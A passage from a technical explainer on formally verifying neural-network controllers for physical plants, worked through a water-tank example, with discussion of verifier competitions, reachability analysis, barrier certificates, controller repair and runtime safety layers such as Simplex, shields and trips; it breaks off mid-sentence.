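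### What current tools can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools that were run on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN won, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. It won again in 2026, when the competition had grown to 13 tools and 3,618 problems.

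ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks closest to a small plant controller. Its 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, compute turn advisories that help aircraft avoid collisions. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check. A tank controller with two inputs and 128 neurons is smaller, so current tools can probably prove that it follows the rule that the valve closes at 4.25 m.

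Another benchmark uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid's generators for a given load. The verifier checks whether the predictions satisfy the power balance and the limits on lines, generators and voltages, within a tolerance. These networks have up to 402 inputs and 680,000 parameters. However, the problems cover only small changes around a load for which a workable solution exists. A grid operator would want assurance across the much larger range of loads that occur in a year.

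A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 2026 benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems test only whether changes to some or all of the pixels can alter the answer. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify, because a verifier can use bounds to settle fewer of its neurons in advance. Designers can also train a network to be easy to verify, but a verifier may still fail to reach a result. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 problems on image classifiers trained this way. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided overall and 14% undecided on the hardest network.

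### From the verified network to the device

A proof applies to the network file that the verifier read. The programmable logic controller (PLC) runs a program converted from that file, on sensor readings that other software has processed. If the conversion or the processing introduces a difference from what was verified, the proof may not hold for the running program.

Rounding is the smallest of these differences. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a device rounds the result of each step. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 on the reference machine still earns points but no longer counts against another tool's proof. Engineers can allow for rounding by leaving a margin. If a verifier shows that the valve opens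 to at most 0.5 and the limit is 0.6, errors in the sixth decimal place are harmless.

Quantisation can cause much larger errors. Engineers often store weights as small integers to save memory and time, which rounds each weight to the nearest step. If the step is 1/128, a weight can be off by up to 1/256. A neuron that adds up 64 inputs, each as large as 1, can be off by up to 64/256 = 0.25, and later layers may amplify the error. The verifier should therefore check the quantised network rather than the original.

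Converting the network into PLC code introduces ordinary programming errors. In a network like CERN's, most of the weight tables have eight rows and eight columns. If a programmer swaps the rows and columns, the table still fits and the program runs without an error message but computes a different function. Fink and colleagues note that model checking the final code can find such errors, although it does not scale to large networks. Running a few thousand inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs takes less computation and would reveal this error at once.

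Scaling errors arise before the network runs. Suppose the tank's controller receives the level as a fraction of the sensor's 5 m range, and the proof that the valve closes applies to fractions of 0.85 and above. A technician installs a sensor with a 6 m range but forgets to change the scaling. The fraction now reaches 0.85 only when the water is at 5.1 m, after the tank has started to overflow. The network and its proof are unchanged, and only the separate trip can prevent the overflow.

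The verifier may also be wrong. Under the stricter of two counting rules in 2025, SobolBox gave 55 incorrect or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT five, CORA two and α,β-CROWN none. SobolBox is unsound by design, because it infers from samples that no violation exists. Under the other rule, which accepted slightly inexact counterexamples, SobolBox's count rose to 437 and CORA's to 20, so the totals depend heavily on how the organisers judge borderline cases.

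Such errors are often discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes some problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. These checks may become more necessary as developers write verifiers with AI coding tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was built in two months with Claude Code.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no comparably quick check for a proof. Kaulen and colleagues name separately checkable proofs as a long-term goal for verifiers. Until then, a utility could run two verifiers on the same problem, though their agreement is weaker evidence if they share code, as some competition entrants do.

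### Why correct commands are not enough

Suppose a verifier proves that the tank's controller closes the inlet valve at every reading of 4.25 m or higher, and the PLC runs the exact network that was verified. A network that always kept the valve closed would pass the same check, and the tank would be empty within minutes. The engineer can also require the valve to open when the level is low, but other gaps remain.

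The 4.25 m figure came from a hand calculation based on the valve, the signal delay and the outflow, none of which is part of the network. If the valve wears and takes 20 s to close instead of 10 s, the water rises by 40 cm after the close command instead of 24 cm. It then reaches 4.65 m and sets off the trip, even though every command followed the rule.

Fink and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes turn a requirement over time into one about single commands, but that feedback, delayed consequences and instability can make this impossible. On the tank, each command changes the level that the network reads a few seconds later, while the valve is still moving in response to earlier commands. To prove that the water stays below 5.0 m, a verifier needs a model of the tank, the valve and the delay, and has to track how they interact with the network from one command to the next.

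## What can be proved about the controller and the plant together?

In closed-loop verification, engineers join the network to a mathematical model of the plant and prove how the two behave together over time. The tank's model is

dh/dt = (0.5u − q) / 10,

where h is the level, u the valve opening from 0 to 1 and q the outflow. This simple version treats the valve as moving instantly, although the tank's valve actually takes 10 s to close.

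### A proof for the tank, and how it fails

Suppose a verifier has shown, for instance by bound propagation, that the network never opens the inlet beyond 20% while the level is between 4.4 and 4.5 m. At 20%, the inflow is 0.1 m³/s, and the outflow is always at least that much, so the level cannot rise within this band. A level that starts below the band would have to rise through it to pass 4.5 m, so it never passes 4.5 m, however long the plant runs and whatever the network does at lower levels.

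This proof combines a check on the network with algebra about the tank that depends on the outflow. Suppose a factory downstream closes and the minimum outflow drops to 0.05 m³/s. At 20% opening, the level now rises 5 mm a second, so water at 4.5 m reaches the rim 100 s later unless the trip stops it. The network still satisfies the verified rule, but the proof no longer applies. If someone noticed the change in outflow, they could make the proof valid again by lowering the limit from 20% to 10%.

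The slow valve also invalidates the proof. If the valve is fully open when the water reaches 4.4 m, the signal delay and the 8 s the valve takes to close down to 20% let the level rise to 4.64 m, which sets off the trip. The delay alone would be harmless because it adds 8 cm, which is within the 10 cm band. The model must include the valve's position as a second state variable to account for the slow closing, because a level of 4.4 m is safe when the valve is nearly shut but not when it is fully open.

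### Following sets of states through time

Few plants allow such a short argument. The general method is reachability analysis, which computes all the states the plant could reach. The software starts from a set of states, such as all levels between 3.9 and 4.1 m. It bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in the set, uses the plant model to compute the states the plant could reach one control step later, and repeats both operations on the result. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the modelled plant is safe for the period they cover.

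As Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), no algorithm can decide safety for every system that mixes continuous motion with switching. Tools therefore compute sets that are certain to contain every state the system can reach but may also include states it cannot. This overestimate can grow at every step.

Suppose a controller reads a tank's level every 5 s while water flows out at a steady 0.2 m³/s. It opens the inlet valve 40% when the level is at the 4.0 m target, adding 8 percentage points for every 10 cm below the target and subtracting 8 for every 10 cm above. Each step moves the level a fifth of the way to the target, so 4.10 m becomes 4.08 m. A tool that uses plain intervals finds that the level is between 3.9 and 4.1 m and the opening between 32% and 48%, but does not track which opening goes with which level. It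 therefore has to allow for a level of 4.1 m with the valve 48% open, which would raise the water to 4.12 m.

| Time | Levels the water can reach | Levels computed with plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.90 to 4.10 m | 3.90 to 4.10 m |
| 5 s | 3.92 to 4.08 m | 3.88 to 4.12 m |
| 10 s | 3.94 to 4.06 m | 3.86 to 4.14 m |
| 25 s | 3.97 to 4.03 m | 3.75 to 4.25 m |
| 45 s | 3.99 to 4.01 m | 3.48 to 4.52 m |

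After 45 s, the tool can no longer rule out a trip, although the water is within 2 cm of its target. The tool can avoid this by keeping the relation between level and opening. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes each set by a formula in the starting state plus a small interval for the remaining error, and keeps this form when the set passes through the network. Earlier tools typically converted the set to plain intervals first.

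Errors still build up over time. When Shen and Chou extended the period for a neural controller on a simulated quadrotor to five times its original length, the computed volume became infinite in 42% of runs. In the other runs, it was typically 19 times the volume they estimated by sampling. Splitting the starting set into parts reduced these figures to 24% and 6 times.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared their method with NNV 2.0, a popular tool that propagates sets, by using both to find the states from which a simulated rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times the size of theirs over a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.2 times the size over 2.5 s. Their method solves a worst-case equation on a grid with 100 points for each state variable, so the rover's three variables need a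 million points and ten variables would need 10²⁰.

A proof over a fixed period also does not cover any later time. At minimum outflow, a network that holds the valve 22% open raises the water level from 4.0 m by only 6 cm in a minute. A one-minute proof therefore succeeds, but the level passes 4.5 m after 500 s.

To cover unlimited time, the software can look for a set that the plant never leaves. In the table, the levels that the water can reach after 5 s all lie inside the starting range. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the water stays between 3.9 and 4.1 m for as long as the model holds. Kresse and colleagues certify a controller for unlimited time when the computed sets stop growing in this way. Plain intervals would never give such a proof for this tank, because each one is wider than the last.

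### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate is a function of the plant's state that can prove safety or stability without computing a sequence of sets. A barrier certificate is a function B that is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its edge. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the plant stays in the region if

dB/dt ≥ −αB wherever B ≥ 0, for some α > 0.

The plant may approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and at the edge it must not move outwards. For the tank, B can be 4.5 − h, and the condition limits the rise in level to α(4.5 − h) metres a second. With α = 0.1 and minimum outflow, the valve may be fully open up to 4.1 m, at most 40% open at 4.4 m and at most 20% open at 4.5 m. The rule that the network stays at or below 20% between 4.4 and 4.5 m also meets the condition if α = 0.4.

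A network that keeps the inlet permanently shut would pass this test too. A Lyapunov certificate excludes it by proving that the plant settles at its target. The certificate is a function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(present state), with 0 < κ < 1.

For the controller that reads the level every 5 s, V can be (h − 4.0)². Each step reduces the distance to the target by 20% and therefore V by 36%, so κ is 0.36. If the inlet were shut, the level would keep falling further below 4.0 m, and V would grow.

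Either condition has to hold at every state in a region, which a network verifier can check. However, the region is often curved, and α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore enclose the region in a box and check that each state in the box either meets the condition or lies outside the region. Requiring the condition throughout the box would often reject a valid certificate. Someone still has to find a suitable V, for example by training a second network, and a failed search does not show that the plant is unsafe.

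A medical case comes close to the tank. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, study a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In their model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak that is proportional to the dose. The network therefore needs to satisfy only one rule:

present concentration + peak rise from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

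A network verifier checks this rule, and a proof in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, extends the result to any number of doses. The proof uses the verifier's result as an axiom, so an error in the verifier would invalidate it. The proof also assumes that each dose has time to peak before the next. Sirman and colleagues call their model simplified because it treats the body as one well-mixed volume. The tank's model makes a similar simplification by ignoring pipes and waves.

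### Reusing a proof about the plant

Control engineers have proved some strategies safe without considering neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for transferring such a proof to a network. It starts from a control envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each state, and a proof that the plant stays safe forever if the controller takes only permitted actions.

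Their running example is a car that follows another at distance d and closes the gap at speed s. If its strongest braking is b, it can still avoid a collision as long as

d ≥ s² / (2b).

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other action only if the car could still brake in time at its next decision.

The tank has the same structure once the model includes the slow valve. If the valve is at position v, above 0.2, and starts to close at minimum outflow, the level rises by another 0.25(v − 0.2)² metres before inflow matches outflow. For a fully open valve, that is the familiar 16 cm. If the level signal has no delay, the water can still be kept below the trip level, or exactly at it, as long as

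h + 0.25(v − 0.2)² ≤ 4.5.

Suppose the network sets the valve once a second. If the valve is fully open when the level is 4.30 m, the network can leave it open, because a second later the level will be 4.34 m, which just satisfies the inequality. At 4.31 m, the network must start closing the valve.

Software turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether an action is permitted in a given state. The network verifier must then show that the network's command passes this test in every state that satisfies the inequality. If the verifier succeeds, the safety proof for the envelope also holds for the network. The verifier doesn't have to follow the plant through time, and engineers can check a retrained network without repeating the proof about the plant.

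Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't directly check these inequalities, which contain squares. Teuber and colleagues replace each curve with straight lines that err on the safe side, split the problem into linear ones, and test any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. One of their problems could have expanded into 39 trillion cases, but their splitting method reduced it to 19,000 queries.

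### What the experiments found

The larger of two cruise-control networks, with four layers of 64 neurons, gave unsafe commands for about 3% of inputs, and some of those commands led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice with extra practice in the unsafe regions. Their tool, N3V, then proved in 124 s that it was safe for unlimited time, except at very small distances, where a backup emergency brake could take over.

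The researchers also tried four tools from the 2022 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify continuous and switching systems. NNV took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s on 0.009% of the states that N3V covered. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR reached no conclusion. The comparison favours N3V because it starts from a finished proof about the car, while the other tools have to analyse the car's motion themselves and were built for limited periods. When the researchers adapted NNV to check safety over unlimited time by leaving out states near the edge of the safe region, one setting "verified" the original network, which was known to crash the car.

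The aircraft tests were harder. The networks, each with 270 neurons, advise a pilot to climb or descend when another plane approaches. Teuber and colleagues checked eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with the other plane in level flight. They proved two safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six each took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours and had thousands of regions with unsafe advice. In one example, the network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, which brought the planes dangerously close six seconds later. When the other plane was climbing or descending, the researchers found unsafe advice even in the two cases that had passed.

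A simulated airship is the clearest example of what proof can add to testing. Its network steered around obstacles in random wind for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe commands across large parts of the input space, and 72 regions with confirmed counterexamples. The failures required particular sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produced. A plant operator would have seen no failures until such a sequence occurred.

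### When the controller misjudges the state

These proofs assume that the network receives the true state. Lin and colleagues drop this assumption and let the measurement error always take the worst value within a bound. In one of their cases, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s while camera software estimates its heading and its distance from the centre line. They took the error bounds from test images made in a flight simulator, and proved that the aircraft would stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 s. The proof holds for bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors in the test images.

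The remaining 0.32% matters if the controller runs for a long time. If errors in service were as frequent as in the tests, an error outside the bounds would occur about every five minutes at one image a second. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer rules that out. At 99.7% coverage, the original controller failed, but Lin and colleagues found other settings that passed, so the analysis also helped to improve the design.

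Their second case is a rover that navigates in the dark. Its navigation error grows until the rover switches on its headlights. For one version of its controller, the researchers compared the worst-case analysis with 10,000 random simulations from each starting state. The simulations missed many states from which a collision was possible. The researchers also calculated how long the rover could safely leave its lights off. A neural network trained to imitate the original controller had to switch the lights on slightly earlier, partly because the imitation was imperfect and partly because the verifier's bounds on it were loose.

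For the tank, the 20% band between 4.4 and 4.5 m can tolerate a sensor error of up to 5 cm in either direction if the valve acts instantly. The water rises to at most 4.45 m, where the sensor reads between 4.40 and 4.50 m and the rule applies. No reasonable error bound covers a sensor stuck at 2.5 m, so that fault needs separate protection.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Blocking the last command before a failure is often too late to prevent it. If the tank's valve is fully open when the water reaches 4.45 m, the water will rise to 4.61 m even if the valve is closed at once. The controller's error came earlier, when it held the valve open past 4.34 m. Retraining can correct this error but may introduce others elsewhere.

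Kresse and colleagues propose a more targeted repair, ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command for each cell. The researchers can train a network directly into this form. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, the software looks for a safer command just before the failure. If none exists, it goes back another step and searches for a longer sequence of safe commands. Two repairs can require different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of changes that satisfies every repair. Verification then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. The procedure ends with either a certified controller or no answer.

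The researchers repaired five cruise-control networks and certified all of them as safe for unlimited time. When the software was given in advance the states that made a crash unavoidable, the repair took about 2 s and changed 8% of the controller's commands. Two methods based on retraining changed 48% and 97%. Another patching method changed only about 1%, but the researchers could not certify the result with the verifier they used.

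In a further test, a car controller had completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cells may never have been dangerous, because the violation could have come from the oversized sets. A needless change does little harm in a cell that the car almost never visits. In a plant, each needless change could reduce output or cause an unwanted shutdown, so an engineer should review the list before installing the patch.

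### The model and the plant

All of these proofs concern a model, and the plant may behave differently. At the Texas City refinery, the liquid level kept rising after outflow exceeded inflow, because the liquid expanded as it was heated. A model that only balanced the flows, like the tank model, could have been used to prove that the level was falling. The error would have been in the model's equation, so better verification software would not have helped.

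Engineers can allow for some of this mismatch by adding a bounded disturbance. For the controller that reads the level every 5 s, suppose the outflow can lie anywhere between 0.16 and 0.24 m³/s instead of exactly 0.2. This variation can shift the level by up to 2 cm per step. At 10 cm from the target, the controller corrects 2 cm per step, so the water still stays between 3.9 and 4.1 m. Li and colleagues show more generally, for Lyapunov certificates, that the plant stays in the region where V ≤ ρ if disturbances never add more than κρ to V in one step.

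Wider bounds make a proof more credible but require a more cautious controller. If the tank's proof covered the case of no outflow, the network would have to keep the inlet shut throughout the band from 4.4 to 4.5 m. That is a minor restriction in return for protection against overflow. But if engineers set a wide bound for every quantity in a complex plant, they may be unable to prove any useful controller safe.

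Plant data can show whether a bound is realistic. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned model, and suggest adding error bounds calibrated on data, for instance with conformal prediction. This technique ranks the model's past errors and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 999 past errors, a new one exceeds the 990th smallest at most 1% of the time if it arises under the same conditions. For a controller that acts every 5 s, 1% could still mean an error beyond the bound about every eight minutes. That requirement of same conditions is also hard to meet where it matters most, because records from ordinary operation cover few periods with worn valves or closed factories.

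Monitoring can detect changes that occur after the proof and break its assumptions. A flow meter on the tank's outlet would show if the outflow dropped below 0.1 m³/s. With the valve at 20% and the outflow at 0.05 m³/s, water at 4.4 m would take another 120 s to reach the rim, which is enough time for an automatic response. Other assumptions are harder to monitor. A slowdown in the valve can't be detected until the valve moves, and a flow meter doesn't measure a leak that bypasses it.

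These replies don't remove the objection, but they replace a general doubt about the model with specific quantities to measure. Testing and simulation also depend on assumptions about the plant, but engineers can more easily leave those unstated. A proof for the tank is useful evidence because it rests on about five measurable limits, such as the smallest outflow and the valve's closing time. If a proof rests on hundreds of limits, many of them estimates, the safety argument depends mostly on whether those estimates are accurate.

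### From benchmarks to real plants

The plants in these studies are small, or the proofs cover only a short time.

| Plant | State variables | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | Unlimited |
| Aircraft avoidance, intruder in level flight | 3 | Unlimited, for two of eight cases |
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 20 s |
| Rover among obstacles | 3 | Up to 5 s |
| Six linked quadrotors | 72 | 2 s |

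The quadrotor results show that size alone no longer rules out verifying a plant. Shen and Chou computed the quadrotors' reachable sets in 0.2 s, and in position the sets were on average only 1.37 times as wide as those they found by sampling. Their results were looser for a ten-jointed robot arm with 40 state variables. Over one second, the computed range of positions for the arm's tip was roughly twice as wide as the sampled range before they split the starting set. Kresse and colleagues took two of their three plants from the 2025 ARCH-COMP category for neural controllers, and they call higher-dimensional plants the most important challenge for future work.

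A distillation column can have as many variables as the quadrotors. A model that tracks the amount and composition of the liquid on each of 40 trays has 80 variables, not counting those for heat exchangers, valves and neighbouring units. The column also responds over minutes or hours, so a proof that covers two seconds shows little about whether the column will overfill.

A grid also involves switching, because each generator may disconnect when its voltage crosses a threshold. A model with two variables for each of 500 generators has 1,000 variables, and the 500 switches give about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of connected and disconnected generators. The Iberian blackout developed through a sequence of these disconnections, so a model with a fixed set of generators could not have represented it.

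Control envelopes can avoid some of this difficulty, because the network verifier has to cover only the controller's inputs, not the whole plant. Engineers still need to prove the envelope safe for the plant, and that proof has to include the neighbouring equipment. They can make the task easier by giving the network less authority. If the network only chooses setpoints within a fixed range, and engineers prove the conventional loop safe for every sequence of setpoints in that range, they can replace or retrain the network without verifying it, as long as that range is still enforced.

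## Can a simpler safety layer contain an unverified controller?

A limit on a network's commands protects the plant only if something enforces it while the plant is running. In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted mechanism checks the learned controller and overrides it when needed for safety. Engineers then have to verify the mechanism and the plant's response to an override, but not the network. The four common arrangements differ mainly in how they respond to danger.

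| Arrangement | Response |
|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | Hands control to a trusted backup controller |
| Shield | Blocks the dangerous action and substitutes another |
| Control barrier function filter | Changes the command to the nearest safe value |
| Safety instrumented system | Moves the plant to a safe state, whatever the controller commands |

### Switching to a backup controller

*Simplex* began as a way to safely test new controllers and update control software on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller runs the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the unverified controller can be a neural network, complex software or even a human pilot.

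A cautious monitor repeats four steps:

1. Read the state of the plant.
2. Work out the worst state the plant could reach before the next check, whatever the unverified controller does.
3. Determine whether the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state.
4. If it could, leave the unverified controller in charge. If not, switch to the backup now.

The backup doesn't have to perform as well as the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. On the tank, the two float switches that keep the level between 2 and 4 m would be enough as a backup, even though they ignore electricity prices.

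Engineers normally have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. On the tank, such a check might let the unverified controller run for another second only if the computer has already found a sequence of backup commands that would stop the water afterwards. If the computer can't find a new sequence, it carries out the last one it stored.

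Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can return control to the network and retrain it after an unsafe command. They tried it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, among other cases. Retraining changes the network's behaviour during operation, and ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification. The Simplex guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the network, but retraining invalidates any earlier estimate of how often the network will need overriding.

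Returning control too early can also cause repeated switching. If the tank's monitor returned control as soon as the level fell below the switching point, a faulty network could reopen the valve and force another override almost at once. The monitor could wait until the level falls to 3.8 m, or until an operator has looked for the cause. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification.

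### Where the tank's override must begin

The monitor has to act early enough for the slowest possible response. Suppose it checks the level once a second. In the worst case, the inlet is fully open, the outflow is at its minimum, and the reading passes the switching point just after a check.

| Cause of further rise | Duration | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the level signal | 2 s | 0.08 m |
| Wait for the next check | 1 s | 0.04 m |
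| Closing of the valve until inflow equals outflow | 8 s | 0.16 m |
| Total | 11 s | 0.28 m |

The rim is at 5.00 m, so the override must begin by the time the sensor reads 5.00 − 0.28 = 4.72 m. The true level at that point is 4.80 m, and the water will peak exactly at the rim. A real switching point would have to be lower to allow for ripples and sensor error.

An override at 4.72 m is useful only as a backup to the trip, which acts at 4.5 m. To prevent the network's mistakes from triggering the trip, the monitor must switch by 4.50 − 0.28 = 4.22 m, or about 4.2 m with a small allowance for error. The utility then can't use the 3 m³ of storage between 4.2 and 4.5 m in normal operation.

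A monitor that also measures the valve's position can make most of that storage usable again. Suppose the valve has been steady at 30%, with the outflow still at its minimum. The water rises 1 cm during the signal delay. In the next second, the network can open the valve to 40% at most, which adds 0.75 cm, and closing it from there adds 1 cm. The total is less than 3 cm, so the override can wait until 4.47 m. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time reachability analysis, which makes such predictions for more complicated plants within the time available for each check. But safety then also depends on the position sensor and on a more complicated program.

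### Blocking individual actions

A grid controller often has to choose between separate actions, such as disconnecting one line or another, and there is no halfway point between them. A shield tests the proposed action before the plant carries it out. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built one for simulated grids. A network proposes an action, and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. The action goes through if

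max ρ ≤ 1,

where ρ is the load on each line as a fraction of its thermal limit. Otherwise, the shield looks through a short list for a safe action that changes as few controls as possible. The paper's appendix describes a simpler version that does nothing when it blocks an action and uses a limit of 0.98.

Malik tested controllers on a small grid in runs of up to 200 steps, some of which began with the forced loss of a line. The "two-level" controller in the table uses a network that chooses broader goals for the grid's layout.

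| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load (ρ) | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Network alone | 164 | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Normal | Network with shield | 188 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Line lost | Network alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line lost | Network with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line lost | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

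The shield roughly tripled survival after the loss of a line. It didn't visibly reduce performance in normal operation, where the average reward per run rose from 1,820 to 2,412, partly because the runs lasted longer. But the reward is a simulator score and doesn't measure what the shield would cost a grid company.

The shielded network's average peak was 14% above the limit, which contradicts Malik's claim that the limit is a hard constraint the shield enforces whatever the network does. A likely explanation is that losing a line can overload the others before the controller has made any choice, and a shield that refuses bad actions can't ensure that a good one exists.

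The evidence is also limited. Malik ran only 20 simulations with a lost line, and the paper describes the controllers inconsistently. On a larger grid, the network without a shield survived every step with a peak load of 0.88, while the two-level controller with a safety filter had a peak load of 0.87, so that test provides almost no evidence about the benefit of filtering.

A shield that simulates only one step ahead misses overloads that develop later. Suppose four parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, share a load of 280 MW equally, and the learned controller proposes disconnecting one. In the simulation, each of the other three carries 93 MW, so the shield allows it. If demand then grows by 10%, each remaining line has to carry 103 MW. Malik leaves such delayed overloads to future work.

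### Changing a command as little as possible

When a command can take any value in a range, a filter can adjust it instead of rejecting it. A control barrier function filter uses the same kind of function B as a barrier certificate. At every step, it takes the network's command u_net and solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖², subject to dB/dt ≥ −αB.

The first part keeps the new command u close to the original, and the second prevents the plant from approaching the edge of the permitted region too fast. With several valves, this is usually a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at each step.

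With one valve, it comes down to choosing the smaller of two numbers. For the tank, B is again 4.5 − h, with α = 0.1. The simple model, dh/dt = (0.5u − q)/10, turns the condition into

u ≤ 2(q + 4.5 − h).

At a level of 4.3 m and an outflow of 0.1 m³/s, the limit is 60%. If the network commands 80%, the filter sends 60% to the valve, but it passes a command of 30% through unchanged.

This model assumes the valve moves instantly, so the choice of α matters. With α = 0.1, the filter begins to restrict a fully open valve at 4.1 m and never requires it to close faster than 8 percentage points a second. The real valve can close at up to 10, and the water stays below 4.5 m even with the 2 s signal delay. With α = 0.4, the valve may stay fully open until the reading is 4.4 m, after which the limit falls three times faster than the valve can move. The water then peaks at 4.64 m and sets off the trip,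 even though the filter has satisfied its formula at every step.

The filter also needs the outflow q. Without a flow meter, it has to assume the minimum of 0.1 m³/s. When customers draw 0.3 m³/s, the network then can't hold the water above 4.3 m, because that takes a 60% valve opening, which the filter blocks at higher levels. A flow meter would remove this restriction, but a faulty reading could make the filter unsafe. If the meter sticks at 0.3 m³/s and the outflow falls to 0.1 m³/s, the filter allows a 60% opening at 4.5 m, and the water keeps rising at 2 cm/s.

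Some plants are too complicated for an engineer to write down a suitable B. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to act as the filter. In training, the filter loses a fixed number of points at each step where it breaks a limit, and further points in proportion to the squared difference between its output and the original command. The fixed penalty is the same whether the water is 1 cm or 50 cm over the limit. Because this filter is also a learned network, engineers would have to verify it before relying on it to contain an unverified controller.

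### The safety instrumented system as the last layer

The tank's high-level trip closes the inlet when the level passes 4.5 m and keeps it closed until someone resets the trip. It doesn't examine the network's commands or predict their effects. ISO/IEC explicitly includes this arrangement, a conventional safety function around equipment that an AI system controls, in the scope of its report.

Safety engineers give a layer credit for reducing risk only if it qualifies as a protection layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires each one to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. An additional level sensor with an alarm is therefore incomplete unless a person or device can respond by stopping the flow.

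The tank's trip is not fully independent of the controller, because they share the inlet valve. In the simplest form of the analysis, a layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor, a valve or an operator with the cause of the danger. A more detailed analysis can give the trip credit against wrong commands, which leave the valve able to close, but not against a jammed valve. The trip's reliability calculation uses a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous valve failures an hour. If every such failure jammed the valve too far open during ordinary control, the tank would overflow about once in 57 years, however good the controller and the trip's logic were.

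A runtime monitor can also count as a layer, but if engineers haven't designed and managed it under IEC 61511, they can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. It must also be sufficiently independent of the controller. The consultancy Kenexis says that a hot standby, a spare that runs alongside the main control unit, does not provide this independence. In the case of a learned controller, two computers running the same network will issue the same wrong command.

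### Conditions for the guarantee

An override can protect the tank only if the monitor receives the true state. If the level sensor sticks at 2.5 m, neither the monitor nor a barrier filter that uses the same sensor will intervene. Smaller errors are easier to handle. If the sensor can read up to 5 cm low, the engineer can lower the monitor's switching point from 4.22 to 4.17 m.

The backup must also take over while recovery is still possible. The 4.72 m figure assumes an outflow of at least 0.1 m³/s. If the outflow stops completely, the water rises 10 cm during the signal delay, 5 cm before the next check and 25 cm while the valve closes. The tank would then overflow after an override at 4.72 m, so the switching point would have to be 4.60 m. The backup must also keep the tank safe after it recovers, so shutting the inlet is not enough on its own.

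Even a correct, timely override has no effect if the final element fails. An inlet valve that sticks at 40% can defeat the Simplex backup, the barrier filter and the trip, because all three act through it.

Finally, the layer must not share a cause of failure with the controller. Engineers can find a shared sensor, power supply or computer on a drawing, but a shared assumption is harder to spot. Suppose an engineer trains the network in a simulator where the valve closes in 10 s and uses the same figure to set the monitor's switching point. If the worn valve really takes 20 s, the network closes it too late. The override at 4.22 m also acts too late to prevent a trip, because the water still rises to 4.66 m. An override at 4.72 m would let the tank overflow. Timing the real valve at each proof test would expose the error in both the simulator and the monitor.

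### Why the controller still matters

It's tempting to conclude that a good trip makes the quality of the controller a purely commercial matter. The arithmetic is against this. With the valve tested twice a year, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0066, and

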